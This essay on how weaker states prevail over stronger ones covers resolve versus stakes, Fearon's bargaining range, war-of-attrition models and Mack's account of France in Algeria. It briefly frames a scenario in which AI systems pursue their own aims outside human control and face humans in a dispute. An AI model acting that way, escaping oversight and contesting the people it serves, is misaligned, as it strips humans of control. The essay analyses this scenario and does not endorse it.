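# Asymmetric Resolve: When Weaker States Prevail over Stronger Ones, and Whether Humans Could Do the Same with AI

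## What it means for a weaker state to win by caring more

An asymmetric conflict is one between sides of very unequal material power. The stronger side usually wins. But by Arreguín-Toft's count in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998. Small states have also got their way in disputes short of war, as Iceland did in its fishing disputes with Britain between 1952 and 1976.

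A leading explanation for why weaker states win is that they have more at stake and so will put up with more to get their way. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) gives the best-known version, in which people under occupation fight for survival, the occupier does not, and opposition at home eventually makes the occupier leave. The idea is plausible, but it is very easy to state in a way that fits any outcome, because "caring more" and "winning" can each mean several different things. Those meanings must be separated before anyone can usefully ask whether caring more is enough to win or works only when other conditions hold.

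### Power held and power used

Whether a weaker state's victory is puzzling depends on what "power" means. David Baldwin's 1979 political science paper *Power Analysis and World Politics* uses the word for any situation in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. By that definition, weak states never beat powerful ones, because whoever got their way had the power. Their victories are puzzling only if power means material resources, the people, money, soldiers and weapons that one can count before a dispute begins. Arreguín-Toft, for example, measures power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces. He concedes that this is an imperfect proxy, but one can calculate it without knowing who won.

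Not every measure of power has this merit. Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, proposed a formula in 1975 that Baldwin discusses at some length:

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Here P is a country's perceived power, C its population and territory, E its economic capability, M its military capability, S its strategic purpose and W its will to pursue a national strategy. Because the two brackets are multiplied, a country with no purpose and no will has no power, however large it is. Cline gave the Soviet Union 67.5 units and the United States 35, and part of the gap came from his scores for strategy, which were 0.8 for the Soviet Union and 0.3 for the United States. We can't use a measure of power that already includes will to test whether will can make up for a lack of power. It is better to use "power" only for material resources and to measure will separately.

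A state will not necessarily use all the material power it has. Mack notes that at the peak of the ground war in Vietnam in 1968, the American troops there came to less than a quarter of one percent of the American population. The United States could have sent many more, but the constraints were, in his words, "political, not material". French rule in Indochina is a longer example of the same point. France held the territory for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but gave it up in 1954 when it had nearly 200,000 men in the field, some thirteen times as many.

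Baldwin called this pattern "the paradox of unrealized power" and considered two explanations. The strong state may have had the means but lacked the skill or the will to use them, or it may have had the wrong means. Aircraft with nuclear weapons may help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were no help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Baldwin prefers the second explanation, partly because it requires the analyst to specify who is trying to get whom to do what. He has a point. If the strong state's weapons were useless for the purpose at hand, the weaker state could have won without caring more than its opponent did, so one has to rule this out before attributing the victory to resolve.

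### Five notions in one invented dispute

Suppose a large state and a small one both claim a reservoir on their border. The large state has 40 million people and 200,000 soldiers, and the small one has 1 million people and 8,000 soldiers. With 40 times the people and 25 times the soldiers, the large state is 1,000 times as powerful by Arreguín-Toft's measure. The reservoir supplies half of the small state's drinking water and about 1 percent of the large state's.

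A side's stakes are what it stands to gain or lose from the outcome. If the small state built a desalination plant and then needed the reservoir for only a tenth of its water, its stakes would fall. Its army would stay the same size, and its cabinet might be no more willing to give way if the ministers thought it a disgrace to yield to a threat.

Resolve is the willingness to keep bearing losses and risks rather than give way. Suppose now that nobody builds the plant, but an election replaces ministers who would have held out past a thousand deaths with ministers who would concede after a hundred. The country needs the water as much as ever and has the same soldiers, but its resolve has dropped. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer has done most to separate resolve from stakes. His *Resolve in international politics* (2019) treats resolve as an interaction between the stakes of a situation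 and the traits of whoever faces it, including patience, self-control, attitude to risk and concern for honour. On this view, high stakes are one source of resolve but do not guarantee it. His *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017) uses differences in patience and attitude to risk to help explain why some actors persist in a war while others leave at the first sign of trouble.

Capability is what a side's material power lets it do in the dispute at hand. If the large state bought transport helicopters, it could land troops at the dam within an hour. This would increase its capability, but neither side would want the water more or be willing to suffer more for it.

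A side's reputation for resolve is what others believe about its resolve. That belief may be accurate, but it can change when nothing about the state itself has changed. For example, a forged cabinet minute could persuade every government in the region that a small state would give up at the first casualty, while its cabinet remained as stubborn as ever.

CSBA's *Credibility Matters* defines credibility as the degree to which others believe an actor's threats and promises. The term is most useful when applied to a particular threat. If the small state threatened both to close its roads to the large state's lorries and to capture the large state's capital, only the threat about the lorries would be believed, even though the same cabinet, with the same army and reputation, would be making both.

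Scholars disagree about how much credibility depends on reputation. Press argues in *The Credibility of Power* that German leaders in the 1930s did not judge British and French credibility by those countries' past conduct. Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*, quotes his view that credibility in a crisis depends on whether a country has the power to carry out its threat and an interest in doing so. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagree in War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, reporting that countries that act irresolutely are more likely to face new challenges. The review article *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) finds the field moving towards agreement that reputation matters, though still without a full explanation of how observers form their view of a country's reputation. Observers very likely use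 whatever information they have. In survey experiments, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, found that ordinary citizens judge resolve by capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions together. If Press is right, a small state with no record of standing firm can still make a believable threat, provided that it plainly needs the thing in dispute and has some means of carrying out the threat.

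Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), divides resolve into the willingness to start military action, the willingness to sustain its costs, and the willingness to inflict violence on the opponent. In Libya in 2011, she argues, the United States was quite willing to start but had little willingness to bear or inflict high costs. The distinction helps explain why American threats to compel another state to change course in a crisis have failed more often than not since the Cold War, even though, by her account, the United States carried out every such threat it made between 1945 and 2007. In her reading, Saddam Hussein fully believed before the 2003 invasion that American forces would attack, but he resisted because he doubted, wrongly, that the United States would bear or inflict the costs needed to remove him. The willingness to sustain costs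 matters most to explanations like Mack's, and a state that is quick to start a war may soon lose it.

### Three ways of prevailing

A weaker side can prevail by defeating the stronger side militarily, by outlasting it until it withdraws, or by getting a favourable settlement without a war. Resolve helps in a different way in each case.

A weaker side wins militarily when it destroys or captures so much of its opponent's force that the opponent cannot go on. This happens less often than the phrase "winning a war" suggests. In the postwar conflicts that Mack lists, including Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus and Aden, the local fighters could not have invaded their opponent's homeland and never defeated it militarily. Even the battle of Dien Bien Phu, where the Vietnamese destroyed a French garrison in 1954, involved only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina. France could have raised more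 troops but chose not to. Resolve may keep soldiers in the field long enough to win battles, but they still need the weapons to win them.

In a withdrawal, the stronger side stops fighting while it still has the means to continue. Algeria is a clear case because the weaker side had lost on the ground. General Massu's troops broke the network of the National Liberation Front (FLN), the Algerian independence movement, in the Battle of Algiers, and the FLN never regained the military initiative. France still left within four years, having granted all of the rebels' original demands. Very little can be enough to cause a withdrawal. The United States halted its operations in Somalia after the Battle of Mogadishu killed 18 of its soldiers, an example that Kertzer used in a talk at UC Santa Barbara. To win this way, the weaker side has to survive and keep inflicting harm that matters to the stronger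 side. Resolve helps with both, though a side that its opponent can destroy in a week has no time to demonstrate its resolve.

A favourable settlement without war is harder to recognise. According to an essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, the modern theory of war treats war as a failure of bargaining and tries to explain why states could not negotiate a settlement. Most disputes end without war, and one side usually does better than the other. The weaker state can be said to have prevailed if it got more than it had before, or more than its material power would have led one to expect. In the invented dispute, an agreement that left the small state with nine-tenths of the reservoir would plainly qualify. It would also qualify if the large state never pressed its claim because its ministers expected too much trouble, but historians would find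 almost no evidence of this. Counts of wars therefore miss some of the successes that resolve may have produced, as well as some of the failures, where a small state gave way before anyone noticed a dispute. In such disputes, the small state's actual resolve matters less than what the large state's ministers believe about it, because they will concede to resolve they wrongly imagine but not to real resolve they have failed to notice.

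### Why resolve is hard to measure

Nobody can observe resolve directly. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), summarising a talk by Kertzer, describes it as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and adds that another side's breaking point is not easy to work out. American strategy in Vietnam assumed that North Vietnam would stop supporting the war in the South after a certain number of casualties. By 1967, after years of fighting, the United States still did not know what that number was. According to Arreguín-Toft, the search for it bitterly divided the Johnson administration, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had concluded by then that reaching it would mean virtual genocide.

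The outcome of a conflict does not establish how resolved a state is either. If the small state loses 500 people and keeps the reservoir, we know its breaking point was above 500 but not how far above. If it gives way, we still have to ask whether it was unwilling or unable to continue, because a state that has run out of ammunition may be as resolved as ever.

Explaining a weaker state's victory by its greater resolve is circular if the only evidence of that resolve is that it won. Had it lost, the same reasoning would have shown that the stronger state was more resolved, so no outcome could count against the theory. Baldwin mocked this habit by imagining an analyst who counts two-headed goats, smog and the jawbones of asses as sources of national power, and who concludes, when the country loses a world war, that its leaders must have lacked skill or commitment. His serious target was the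 analyst who could not understand how a country with so many nuclear weapons had failed in Vietnam, and who blamed spineless leadership. He proposed that analysts estimate a state's power before the event and include the likelihood of sufficient commitment in that estimate.

Circular explanations are still a problem in research on resolve. Kertzer lists fifteen subjects that scholars have used resolve to explain, from deterrence to terrorism. He complains that they often "infer it tautologically from the outcomes" it is supposed to explain, in a passage quoted in the New York Journal of Books' review of *Resolve in International Politics*.

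One way to avoid this circularity is to measure stakes before the war and use them as a proxy for resolve. Arreguín-Toft does this openly. He accepts that interest and resolve are distinct ideas but uses the words interchangeably because, he argues, they always rise and fall together in practice. That seems too strong, given the example of the two cabinets above. Stakes also depend partly on what leaders believe. Arreguín-Toft points out that Britain persuaded itself before the South African War of 1899–1902 that the fate of its empire depended on two tiny republics. An analyst who is free to decide after the war how much each side "really" had at stake is back to circular reasoning.

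The other way to avoid circularity is to measure the traits as well. Kertzer (2017), in *Microfoundations in international relations*, proposes a two-stage research design for studying things that cannot be observed. In his own work, he first ran experiments on individuals, varying the situation and measuring people's traits in settings unrelated to politics. He then studied military interventions by great powers between 1946 and 2003, again measuring situation and traits separately from the result. Resolve still mattered when measured this way. This is the best available answer to the charge of circularity, but it comes from interventions by great powers, so it is better evidence about why strong states stay or leave than about how much weak ones will endure.

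### The question about AI

If one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to pursue their own aims with major resources outside human control, people could be the weaker side in a dispute with them and might well have more to lose. Would having more to lose give people bargaining leverage, as it seems to have given some small states, or did those states also rely on conditions that people would lack?

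No historical case directly shows whether humans could prevail over a stronger AI by caring more, so we have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. A formal bargaining model can show how much any bargainer, human or not, should gain from having more at stake, but only under the model's assumptions about what each side wants and how much fighting would hurt it. Statistics on past wars show how often weaker sides have won and in what circumstances, but they measure resolve poorly and barely cover disputes without fighting. Case histories are better for finding out why a government gave way, particularly whether it was unwilling to bear the losses or simply had the wrong weapons. Experiments can change the stakes while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with historical cases, but their subjects have very little to lose. Whether any of this evidence applies to AI depends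 on what made the strong states stop. France left Algeria because the war had become too great a burden on the French, and an AI power might have no public to grow tired of a war.

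## Bargaining models of stakes, costs and endurance

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would nearly always have preferred some division of what they are fighting over to the war. Fearon (1995) built a simple bargaining model on this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The model is a good place to start because it includes the weaker state's strong interest in the outcome separately from the stronger state's weak interest, and the two have different effects.

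### The range of settlements

In the reservoir example, the large state's share of the water can be any number from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that it would win a war and take everything. War also costs each side something, which Fearon measures relative to the value of winning. If a state values the reservoir at 100 units and a war would cost it 5, its cost-to-stake ratio, c, is 0.05.

From a war, the large state expects p minus its own c, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. The small state expects 1 − p minus its own c. It therefore prefers any settlement in which the large state's share is less than p plus the small state's c. Both sides would rather settle than fight if the large state's share falls between these two limits:

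p − c(strong) and p + c(weak)

This is the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two ratios, so it exists whenever fighting has any cost. This result holds only if the sides can divide the prize finely and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

Suppose the large state would win nine wars in ten, so p = 0.9, and a war would cost each side 5. The large state values the reservoir at 10 and the small state values it at 100. Their ratios of cost to value are 0.5 and 0.05, and the bargaining range runs from 0.40 to 0.95. If the large state also valued the reservoir at 100, its ratio would fall to 0.05 and the range would run from 0.85 to 0.95.

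The small state's stake affects only the top of the range. If it valued the reservoir at 10, it would hand over all the water rather than fight. At 100 it would fight if the large state demanded more than 0.95, and at 1,000 it would fight over anything above 0.905. The top of the range never drops below 0.9, because even a state that did not mind the costs of war would expect to lose nine times in ten. Even a very high stake therefore guarantees the small state no more than a tenth of the reservoir.

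The large state's stake affects the bottom of the range, which can move much further than the top. With a stake of 100, the large state would fight rather than accept less than 0.85 of the reservoir. With a stake of 10 it would accept 0.40, and with a stake of 5.5 it would give up the whole reservoir rather than fight a war it would almost certainly win. So a small state's high stakes limit how far its opponent can push it below what it would expect from a war. To do much better than that, it needs an opponent for whom war would cost a lot relative to what it could win.

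### Where in the range the sides settle

Where the settlement falls within the range can depend on who makes the demand. In Fearon's simplest game, one side makes a demand and the other must accept it or fight. If each side knows the other's limit, the side making the demand takes everything up to that limit. The large state would get 0.95 of the reservoir if it made the demand and only 0.40 if the small state did, a difference of more than half the reservoir.

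The mathematician John Nash proposed a more even-handed solution in 1950. Each side has a disagreement outcome, which is what it gets if they reach no settlement. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over those outcomes. When both sides value each unit of the prize equally, each gets its disagreement outcome plus half of what the two sides together save by agreeing.

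In one of Fearon's examples, two people are dividing $100. They could instead fight, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each one's disagreement outcome is $30 on average. Agreeing saves them $40 in total, and Nash's solution splits that saving equally, so each gets $50. If the fight would cost the second person $60, her disagreement outcome falls to −$10 and agreeing saves $80. The split becomes $70 to $30, and she gets less because a failure to agree would hurt her more.

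Nash's solution gives the large state a share of the reservoir equal to p plus half of the small state's ratio minus the large state's ratio. The table shows this share for several combinations of stakes and costs, with p fixed at 0.9 and the large state's cost of war fixed at 5.

| Large state's stake | Small state's stake | War's cost to small state | Bargaining range (large state's share) | Nash settlement (large state's share) |
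|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.40 to 0.95 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.95 |

When the stakes are equal, the small state gets a tenth of the water, matching its one-in-ten chance of winning a war. When only the small state cares a great deal, it gets about a third. In the last row, the small state cares just as much, but a war would wreck the dam and flood its towns, so its share drops to a twentieth.

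The small state in the last row would gain no more by winning than in the row above, but it would lose twelve times as much by fighting. People would usually say it has more at stake, since it could lose its towns as well as its water. "Having more to lose" can thus mean a reason to hold out or a reason to settle, and often means both. If a state's stake and its costs of fighting rise in the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same and the state gains no leverage.

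### Why the sides may fight anyway

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, the question is why they sometimes fail to reach it. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.

A strong state with a low stake is more cautious about risking war to test whether a weaker state is bluffing. Suppose the large state, with its stake of 10, does not know whether the small state values the reservoir at 100 or at 10. It could safely demand 0.95 of the reservoir, or it could demand all of it, which the small state would accept if its stake were 10 but fight over if its stake were 100. Since a war is worth only 0.40 to the large state, demanding everything makes sense only if it is at least 92 percent sure that the small state's stake is low. If the large state's own stake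 were 100, a war would be worth 0.85 to it, and it would demand everything if it were more than 67 percent sure.

The small state would announce that its stake is 100 whether or not this was true, so the large state learns nothing from the announcement. On 18 July 1914 Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but the warning did little to change German minds.

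To convince others of its resolve, a state has to do something that a less resolved state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising its troops or making a public commitment that its leaders would suffer for breaking. Many of these actions raise the risk of war. Fearon adds that a small state or group may even fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subdue, and he gives Finland and the Chechens as possible examples.

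A weaker-looking side may also be hiding its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much their own army had improved. They could not easily share what they knew, because the Russians would not have believed claims about the army's quality, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. Standing firm may not reveal military strength either. Fearon writes that leaders in crises very commonly revise their view of an opponent's resolve, but that he knows of no clear case in which they revised their estimate of an opponent's military strength because it refused to back down.

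His other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it. Suppose the reservoir is worth 10 a year to the small state for ten years. The small state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 percent chance from next year, when the large state finishes a new air base. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 to the small state. If it waits and the large state sets the terms, it can get at most 10 from this year's water and 0.1 × 90 − 5 = 4 from later years, which is just enough to keep it from fighting then. That totals 14, so it fights now. Both sides would prefer a deal that guaranteed the small state 40 percent of the water for ten years, but nobody can hold the large state to that promise once it has the air base.

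In this example the small state understands its opponent perfectly and fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later. The same problem can make a weak state refuse to make even a small concession. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

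Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory all result from large, rapid shifts in power. He also doubts that private information can explain long wars, since people who have fought each other for years usually know a good deal about each other's resolve. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. A weaker side may therefore have to keep fighting even after it has proved its resolve, because its opponent cannot make a promise that the weaker side could safely accept.

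### Outlasting the opponent

France was the stronger side in Algeria, but it left while it could still fight. The war of attrition model describes this better than Fearon's model, which treats war as a single gamble that one side wins outright. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the war of attrition model in 1974 to study contests between animals. In it, both sides suffer steady losses until one quits and the other takes the prize.

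In the standard version of the model, which Levin (2004) sets out in *Wars of Attrition*, the side that values the prize more does not necessarily win. Suppose the small state values the prize at 10, the large state values it at 2, and each loses 1 for every month the contest lasts. There are several equilibria, meaning pairs of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its own plan alone. In one, the large state quits at once because it expects the small state never to quit. In another, the small state quits at once, despite valuing the prize five times as much, because it expects the large state never to quit.

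The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side quits at random at a steady rate. A side will leave its decision to chance only if quitting now and staying a little longer are equally good. Staying costs each side 1 a month, so the expected gain from staying must also be 1 a month. The small state values the prize at 10, so the large state must quit at a rate of one-tenth a month. The large state values the prize at only 2, so the small state must quit at a rate of one-half a month. The small state therefore quits at five times the large state's rate, and it quits first five times in six.

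This happens because each side's rate of quitting depends on its opponent's stake, not its own. The small state values the prize so highly that even a slim chance each month of the large state quitting is enough to keep it fighting. The large state values the prize less and will keep fighting only for a good chance of an early victory, so the small state must be more likely to quit. The fight lasts one and two-thirds months on average and costs each side 1.67. Each side's expected winnings are also 1.67 (a sixth of 10 for the small state and five-sixths of 2 for the large one), so on average neither gains by fighting.

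Few economists who work on the model treat this result as a forecast. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls it "an implausible prediction", and Levin suggests it may be more realistic for the side with the lower value to drop out immediately. It would be a mistake to cite the mixed equilibrium as evidence that caring more makes a state lose, because the result requires both sides to know each other's stakes and costs exactly, to face costs that never change, and to be able to bear them forever.

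Nalebuff and Riley (1985) show in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* that when each contestant knows only its own value, there is a continuum of equilibria, so uncertainty about the other side's stakes does not by itself determine which side gives in. In some of these equilibria, one group of animals is very aggressive and the other very passive, though the groups may differ only in a visible trait, such as colour, that has no bearing on the fight. They suggest allowing a small chance that an animal becomes enraged and will never give in, which leaves only one equilibrium.

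Levin analyzes the effect of such stubbornness when the stakes are known. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that each state will never quit. The longer a state holds out, the more convinced its opponent becomes that it is stubborn. Eventually, any state willing to quit has done so. Both sides must reach that point at the same moment, since no state willing to quit would hold out once it was certain that its opponent never would. At the rates above, the small state would get there in about 9 months and the large state in about 46. These times can match only if the large state is very likely to quit at the start, which it does 97 percent of the time with these numbers. The small state's high rate of quitting made it lose before, but here it helps the small state win because each month it holds out is stronger evidence that it will never quit.

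Other things being equal, the side with more at stake now has the advantage, but a reputation for stubbornness can offset it. In the same example, the two sides would be evenly matched if the large state had a 40 percent chance of being stubborn and the small state had a 1 percent chance. In the extreme case that Gieczewski mentions, a side that everyone knows is not stubborn must surrender immediately to an opponent that has any chance of being stubborn, however small, whatever each side has at stake.

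Gieczewski's own remedy is to let the costs of fighting change during the war. A bad harvest, a lost battle or a shift in public opinion makes the war harder for one side and easier for the other, and both sides can see this. Under fairly mild assumptions, there is again only one equilibrium. Each side surrenders once conditions become bad enough for it, and until one does, both fight on in the hope that conditions will shift in their favor. A side with a bigger prize or lower costs is more likely to win, partly because it will endure worse conditions and partly because its opponent, knowing this, gives up sooner.

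He also allows one side to concede part of the prize and keep fighting over the rest. This is never worthwhile if the prize is money that both sides value alike, but it can be if they value different parts, because the concession may remove more of the opponent's reason to fight than of one's own. A large state that wanted the reservoir mainly for electricity might give up the drinking water and face a much less determined enemy. The small state's resolve would have won it the drinking water, but it might then be unable to win the rest.

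A third remedy, in Myatt's (2005) *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, assumes that neither side can see the other's stake, and adds a distant deadline or a small chance that a side will be unable to stop. As the deadline recedes or that chance shrinks towards zero, the side that others believe to be weaker almost always quits at once, even if it actually values the prize more. The outcome depends on the range of stakes that each side's opponent thinks possible, particularly the very high ones. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a contestant tends to make it stronger, so a small state could do well if its opponent thinks it might be fanatical.

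If the less determined side gives up at the start, however, there is no war, so the remedies don't explain why wars are fought. In *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, Agastya and McAfee (2006) explain why the weaker contestant may not concede immediately, using a model in which a side has to win a series of battles. Depending on the equilibrium, the two sides either fight to the finish or stop fighting without a winner. Gieczewski's version also allows a real delay before one side concedes, as long as the sides are fairly evenly matched.

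Some evidence suggests that real wars resemble attrition. *What Determines the Duration of War?* applies a statistical test from research on animal contests to wars between states. If the sides gave up after comparing their strengths, the loser should quit sooner when the winner is more powerful. Instead, wars last longer when either the winner or the loser is more powerful, which fits a contest in which each side fights until it reaches its own limit. The test covers power but not stakes, so it doesn't show whether the side that cared more lasted longer.

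### Taking risks and bearing losses

Some disputes leave the sides no time to wear each other down. In a nuclear crisis, for example, neither side would choose a war, but each can take steps that make one more likely and wait for the other to back away. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a competition in risk-taking. The side that can tolerate a higher risk of disaster should get its way, even if the disaster would be equally bad for both.

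If a side expects its opponent to yield unless disaster comes first, the highest risk of disaster it should accept is its gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from the disaster. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the small state and 10 to the large one, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. The small state can then accept a risk of up to 50 percent, and the large state only 9 percent. But if the small state would lose 1,000 in the disaster, its limit also falls to 9 percent and it has no advantage. As with the flooded towns, caring more about winning helps only if the disaster is not worse in the same proportion. The small state also needs a way to create a danger that its opponent shares, because a government that can endanger only its own people has little bargaining power.

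*War power and the willingness to suffer* (Rosen, 1972) applied a similar idea to ordinary wars. It defines power in war as the ability to harm and the willingness to suffer harm, so a weaker side can make up for its lack of strength by bearing more. Suppose the large state's government will stop after losing 100 soldiers. If the small state can kill 10 a month and loses 200 of its own people a month, it wins after ten months, provided that it can bear 2,000 deaths. If it can kill only 5 a month, it has to bear 4,000. If it can't kill any, it can't win this way, however many deaths it can bear.

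Slantchev's *The Power to Hurt* (2003) likewise separates the ability to impose costs from the ability to bear them. In its model, two states may fight for a while even though each knows everything about the other and fighting brings them only costs.

Vietnam shows how much heavier the weaker side's losses can be. The American Defense Department counted 46,498 Americans and 950,765 Communists killed in action between 1965 and 1974. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, thinks the Communist figure is considerably too high, but General Giap, who led the North Vietnamese army, accepted a figure of half a million in a 1969 interview. Even that is more than ten times the American count for the whole period. Mueller finds that the Communists' military losses, relative to population, were almost unprecedented in the previous 150 years.

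Mueller does not think the stakes explain the losses that North Vietnam accepted. The United States was not trying to overthrow the government in Hanoi, which could have stopped fighting in the South and kept its own state. American planners also knew that guerrillas in Greece, the Philippines and Malaya had given up when their prospects faded, and Mueller thinks it was reasonable, though mistaken, to expect the same in Vietnam. The North Vietnamese leaders may have valued unification enormously, but showing this requires evidence other than the losses they accepted. What Rosen calls willingness to suffer is closer to resolve than to stakes.

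### What the models assume

All these models take some of the most important unknowns as given. In the reservoir example, p, the large state's chance of winning, stays at 0.9 however determined the small state is. If determination kept the small state's soldiers in the field and cut p to 0.6, the bargaining range would fall from 0.40–0.95 to 0.10–0.65. With p fixed at 0.9, no increase in the small state's stake could lower the range that much. Resolve may therefore matter most through its effect on the fighting, which Fearon's model leaves out.

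Fearon's range and the war of attrition use only the ratio of each side's costs to its own stakes, and don't compare how strongly the two sides feel. Even if a small state is known to care ten times as much as its opponent, one also has to know how much fighting would hurt each side by its own standards. If fighting barely hurts the opponent, as might be true of an AI power, it would accept little less than p even if its interest in the prize were trivial.

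Even with good estimates of all these quantities, the models would not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a given crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A small state may likewise get a good settlement by luck, because it happened to make the last offer or faced an opponent who overestimated it.

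Finally, the models treat each state as a single person who both decides on the war and bears its costs. Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs, although he considers such cases very important in practice. The large state's cost of 5 therefore rests on a guess about its politics. Its government may accept 0.40 of the reservoir to avoid a war if the losses would fall on conscripts whose parents vote, but the same number of deaths among foreign mercenaries may hardly lower its demands.

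## Andrew Mack's comparison of small wars lost by large powers

Mack looked mainly at wars that industrial powers fought abroad against nationalist movements after 1945. He argued that the large powers lost these wars because they were divided at home over whether the wars were worth fighting. The bargaining models do not depend on such divisions within a state.

### A war that is total for only one side

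Mack starts from the fact that the large power can occupy the insurgents' country, but the insurgents cannot invade the large power. Defeat would leave the insurgents' country under a foreign army's control, while the large power's soldiers would go home to a country that was never in danger. Mack therefore calls the war "total" for the insurgents and "limited" for the large power. The wealth and technology that make the large power stronger also give it less to lose. Arreguín-Toft calls this difference in stakes an interest asymmetry.

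Occupation gives rival groups a common enemy and makes them more willing to accept losses. But Mack adds that high stakes lead to resistance only if people also see it as a workable alternative to surrender. He notes that most people in Nazi-occupied Europe did not see it that way until the war had turned against Germany. Communists, for whom surrender meant death, often led the early resistance.

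The large power has no common danger to unite it. When Britain faced invasion in the Second World War, its parties suspended elections and formed a coalition, and nobody expected the army to compete with other departments for money, as it must in a smaller war. A government fighting a limited war usually expects a quick victory and sees no need to mobilise fully, and if it wins quickly there is little to argue about. If the war drags on, the government may have to raise taxes or draft more men, and the people taxed or drafted will ask why.

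Soldiers ask the same question. Mack points to the mutinies and desertions among American troops in the last years of the Vietnam War. He thinks moral objections also depend on the stakes, since the British public accepted the firebombing of Dresden when Britain was fighting for survival.

### How military losses become political costs

To win, the insurgents have to avoid defeat, be seen to be undefeated, and keep imposing costs on the large power. Mack calls the soldiers killed and equipment destroyed direct costs. Indirect costs are psychological and political, such as bitter public argument and the loss of support for the government's other plans. Direct costs matter strategically only when they produce indirect ones. For example, losing 500 soldiers may not change a large power's policy at all if volunteers replace them, but it could split the governing party if the government has to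 extend conscription.

Guerrilla fighting tends to push the large power towards sending more troops. If its army spreads out to control territory, small units are open to attack, but if it concentrates its forces, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops solves this problem but increases opposition at home, and bringing troops back to calm that opposition makes the military problem worse.

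After a while the quarrel over the war becomes a problem in itself, because it takes up time and goodwill that politicians need for everything else. Mack thinks leaders give in because the balance of political forces has moved against them and they have no choice, not because they gradually come to see the war as wrong. Arreguín-Toft uses the term political vulnerability for the likelihood that the public in a democracy, or rival elites in an authoritarian state, will force leaders to stop before they reach their aims. Mack tries to explain why the stronger side becomes unwilling to accept more suffering, while Rosen asked how much each side would accept.

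### France in Algeria, 1954–1962

French leaders treated Algeria as a major interest when the war began. France had ruled it for some 130 years, about a million French settlers lived there, and its departments were legally part of the French Republic. A few days after the FLN began its revolt in 1954, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that "the only negotiation is war". Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, finds leading supporters of French Algeria in almost every part of French politics. The Socialist leader Guy Mollet had called the war "stupid and leading nowhere", and his coalition won the election of January 1956 on a promise of peace. Once in power, he said that France without Algeria would be nothing, and his government sent large numbers of conscripts there.

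According to Mack, the first French repression turned ordinary Algerians against France, which the militants had been unable to do by themselves. When France then offered concessions, the insurgents were already demanding much more. France eventually deployed 400,000 men, and as the force grew, the war affected life in France more.

The Battle of Algiers began in January 1957, when the government's minister in Algeria gave Massu and his paratroopers full powers in the city, where the FLN was waging a campaign of urban terrorism. Massu broke a general strike within a month and won the battle in nine. He relied heavily on torture. Arreguín-Toft writes that when the French public learned of the torture, opposition grew in France and resistance revived in Algeria. Mack also thinks Massu's methods helped turn French opinion against the war, so the way the army won the city made the war harder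 to continue.

The army also won in the countryside. By 1958 it had built electric fences and minefields along the Moroccan and Tunisian borders, which cut the FLN off from most of its weapons and recruits. From 1959 General Maurice Challe cleared the interior one sector at a time. In the summer of 1960 Ferhat Abbas, the head of the Algerian government in exile, warned his colleagues that the forces inside the country could not survive for long without fresh troops, weapons and money. Yet Algeria became independent two years later, and most French voters supported President Charles de Gaulle's decision to grant independence.

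The Algerian side of the war fits less well with the picture of a people united by total war. Merom reports that about 200,000 Muslims were fighting on the French side in 1961, while the FLN had only about 20,000 regular fighters in Algeria at its peak in 1958. When the FLN told Algerians to boycott referendums in 1958 and 1961, many Muslims voted anyway. The French may have pressured some of these people to serve or vote, but the FLN evidently did not need a united population to outlast France.

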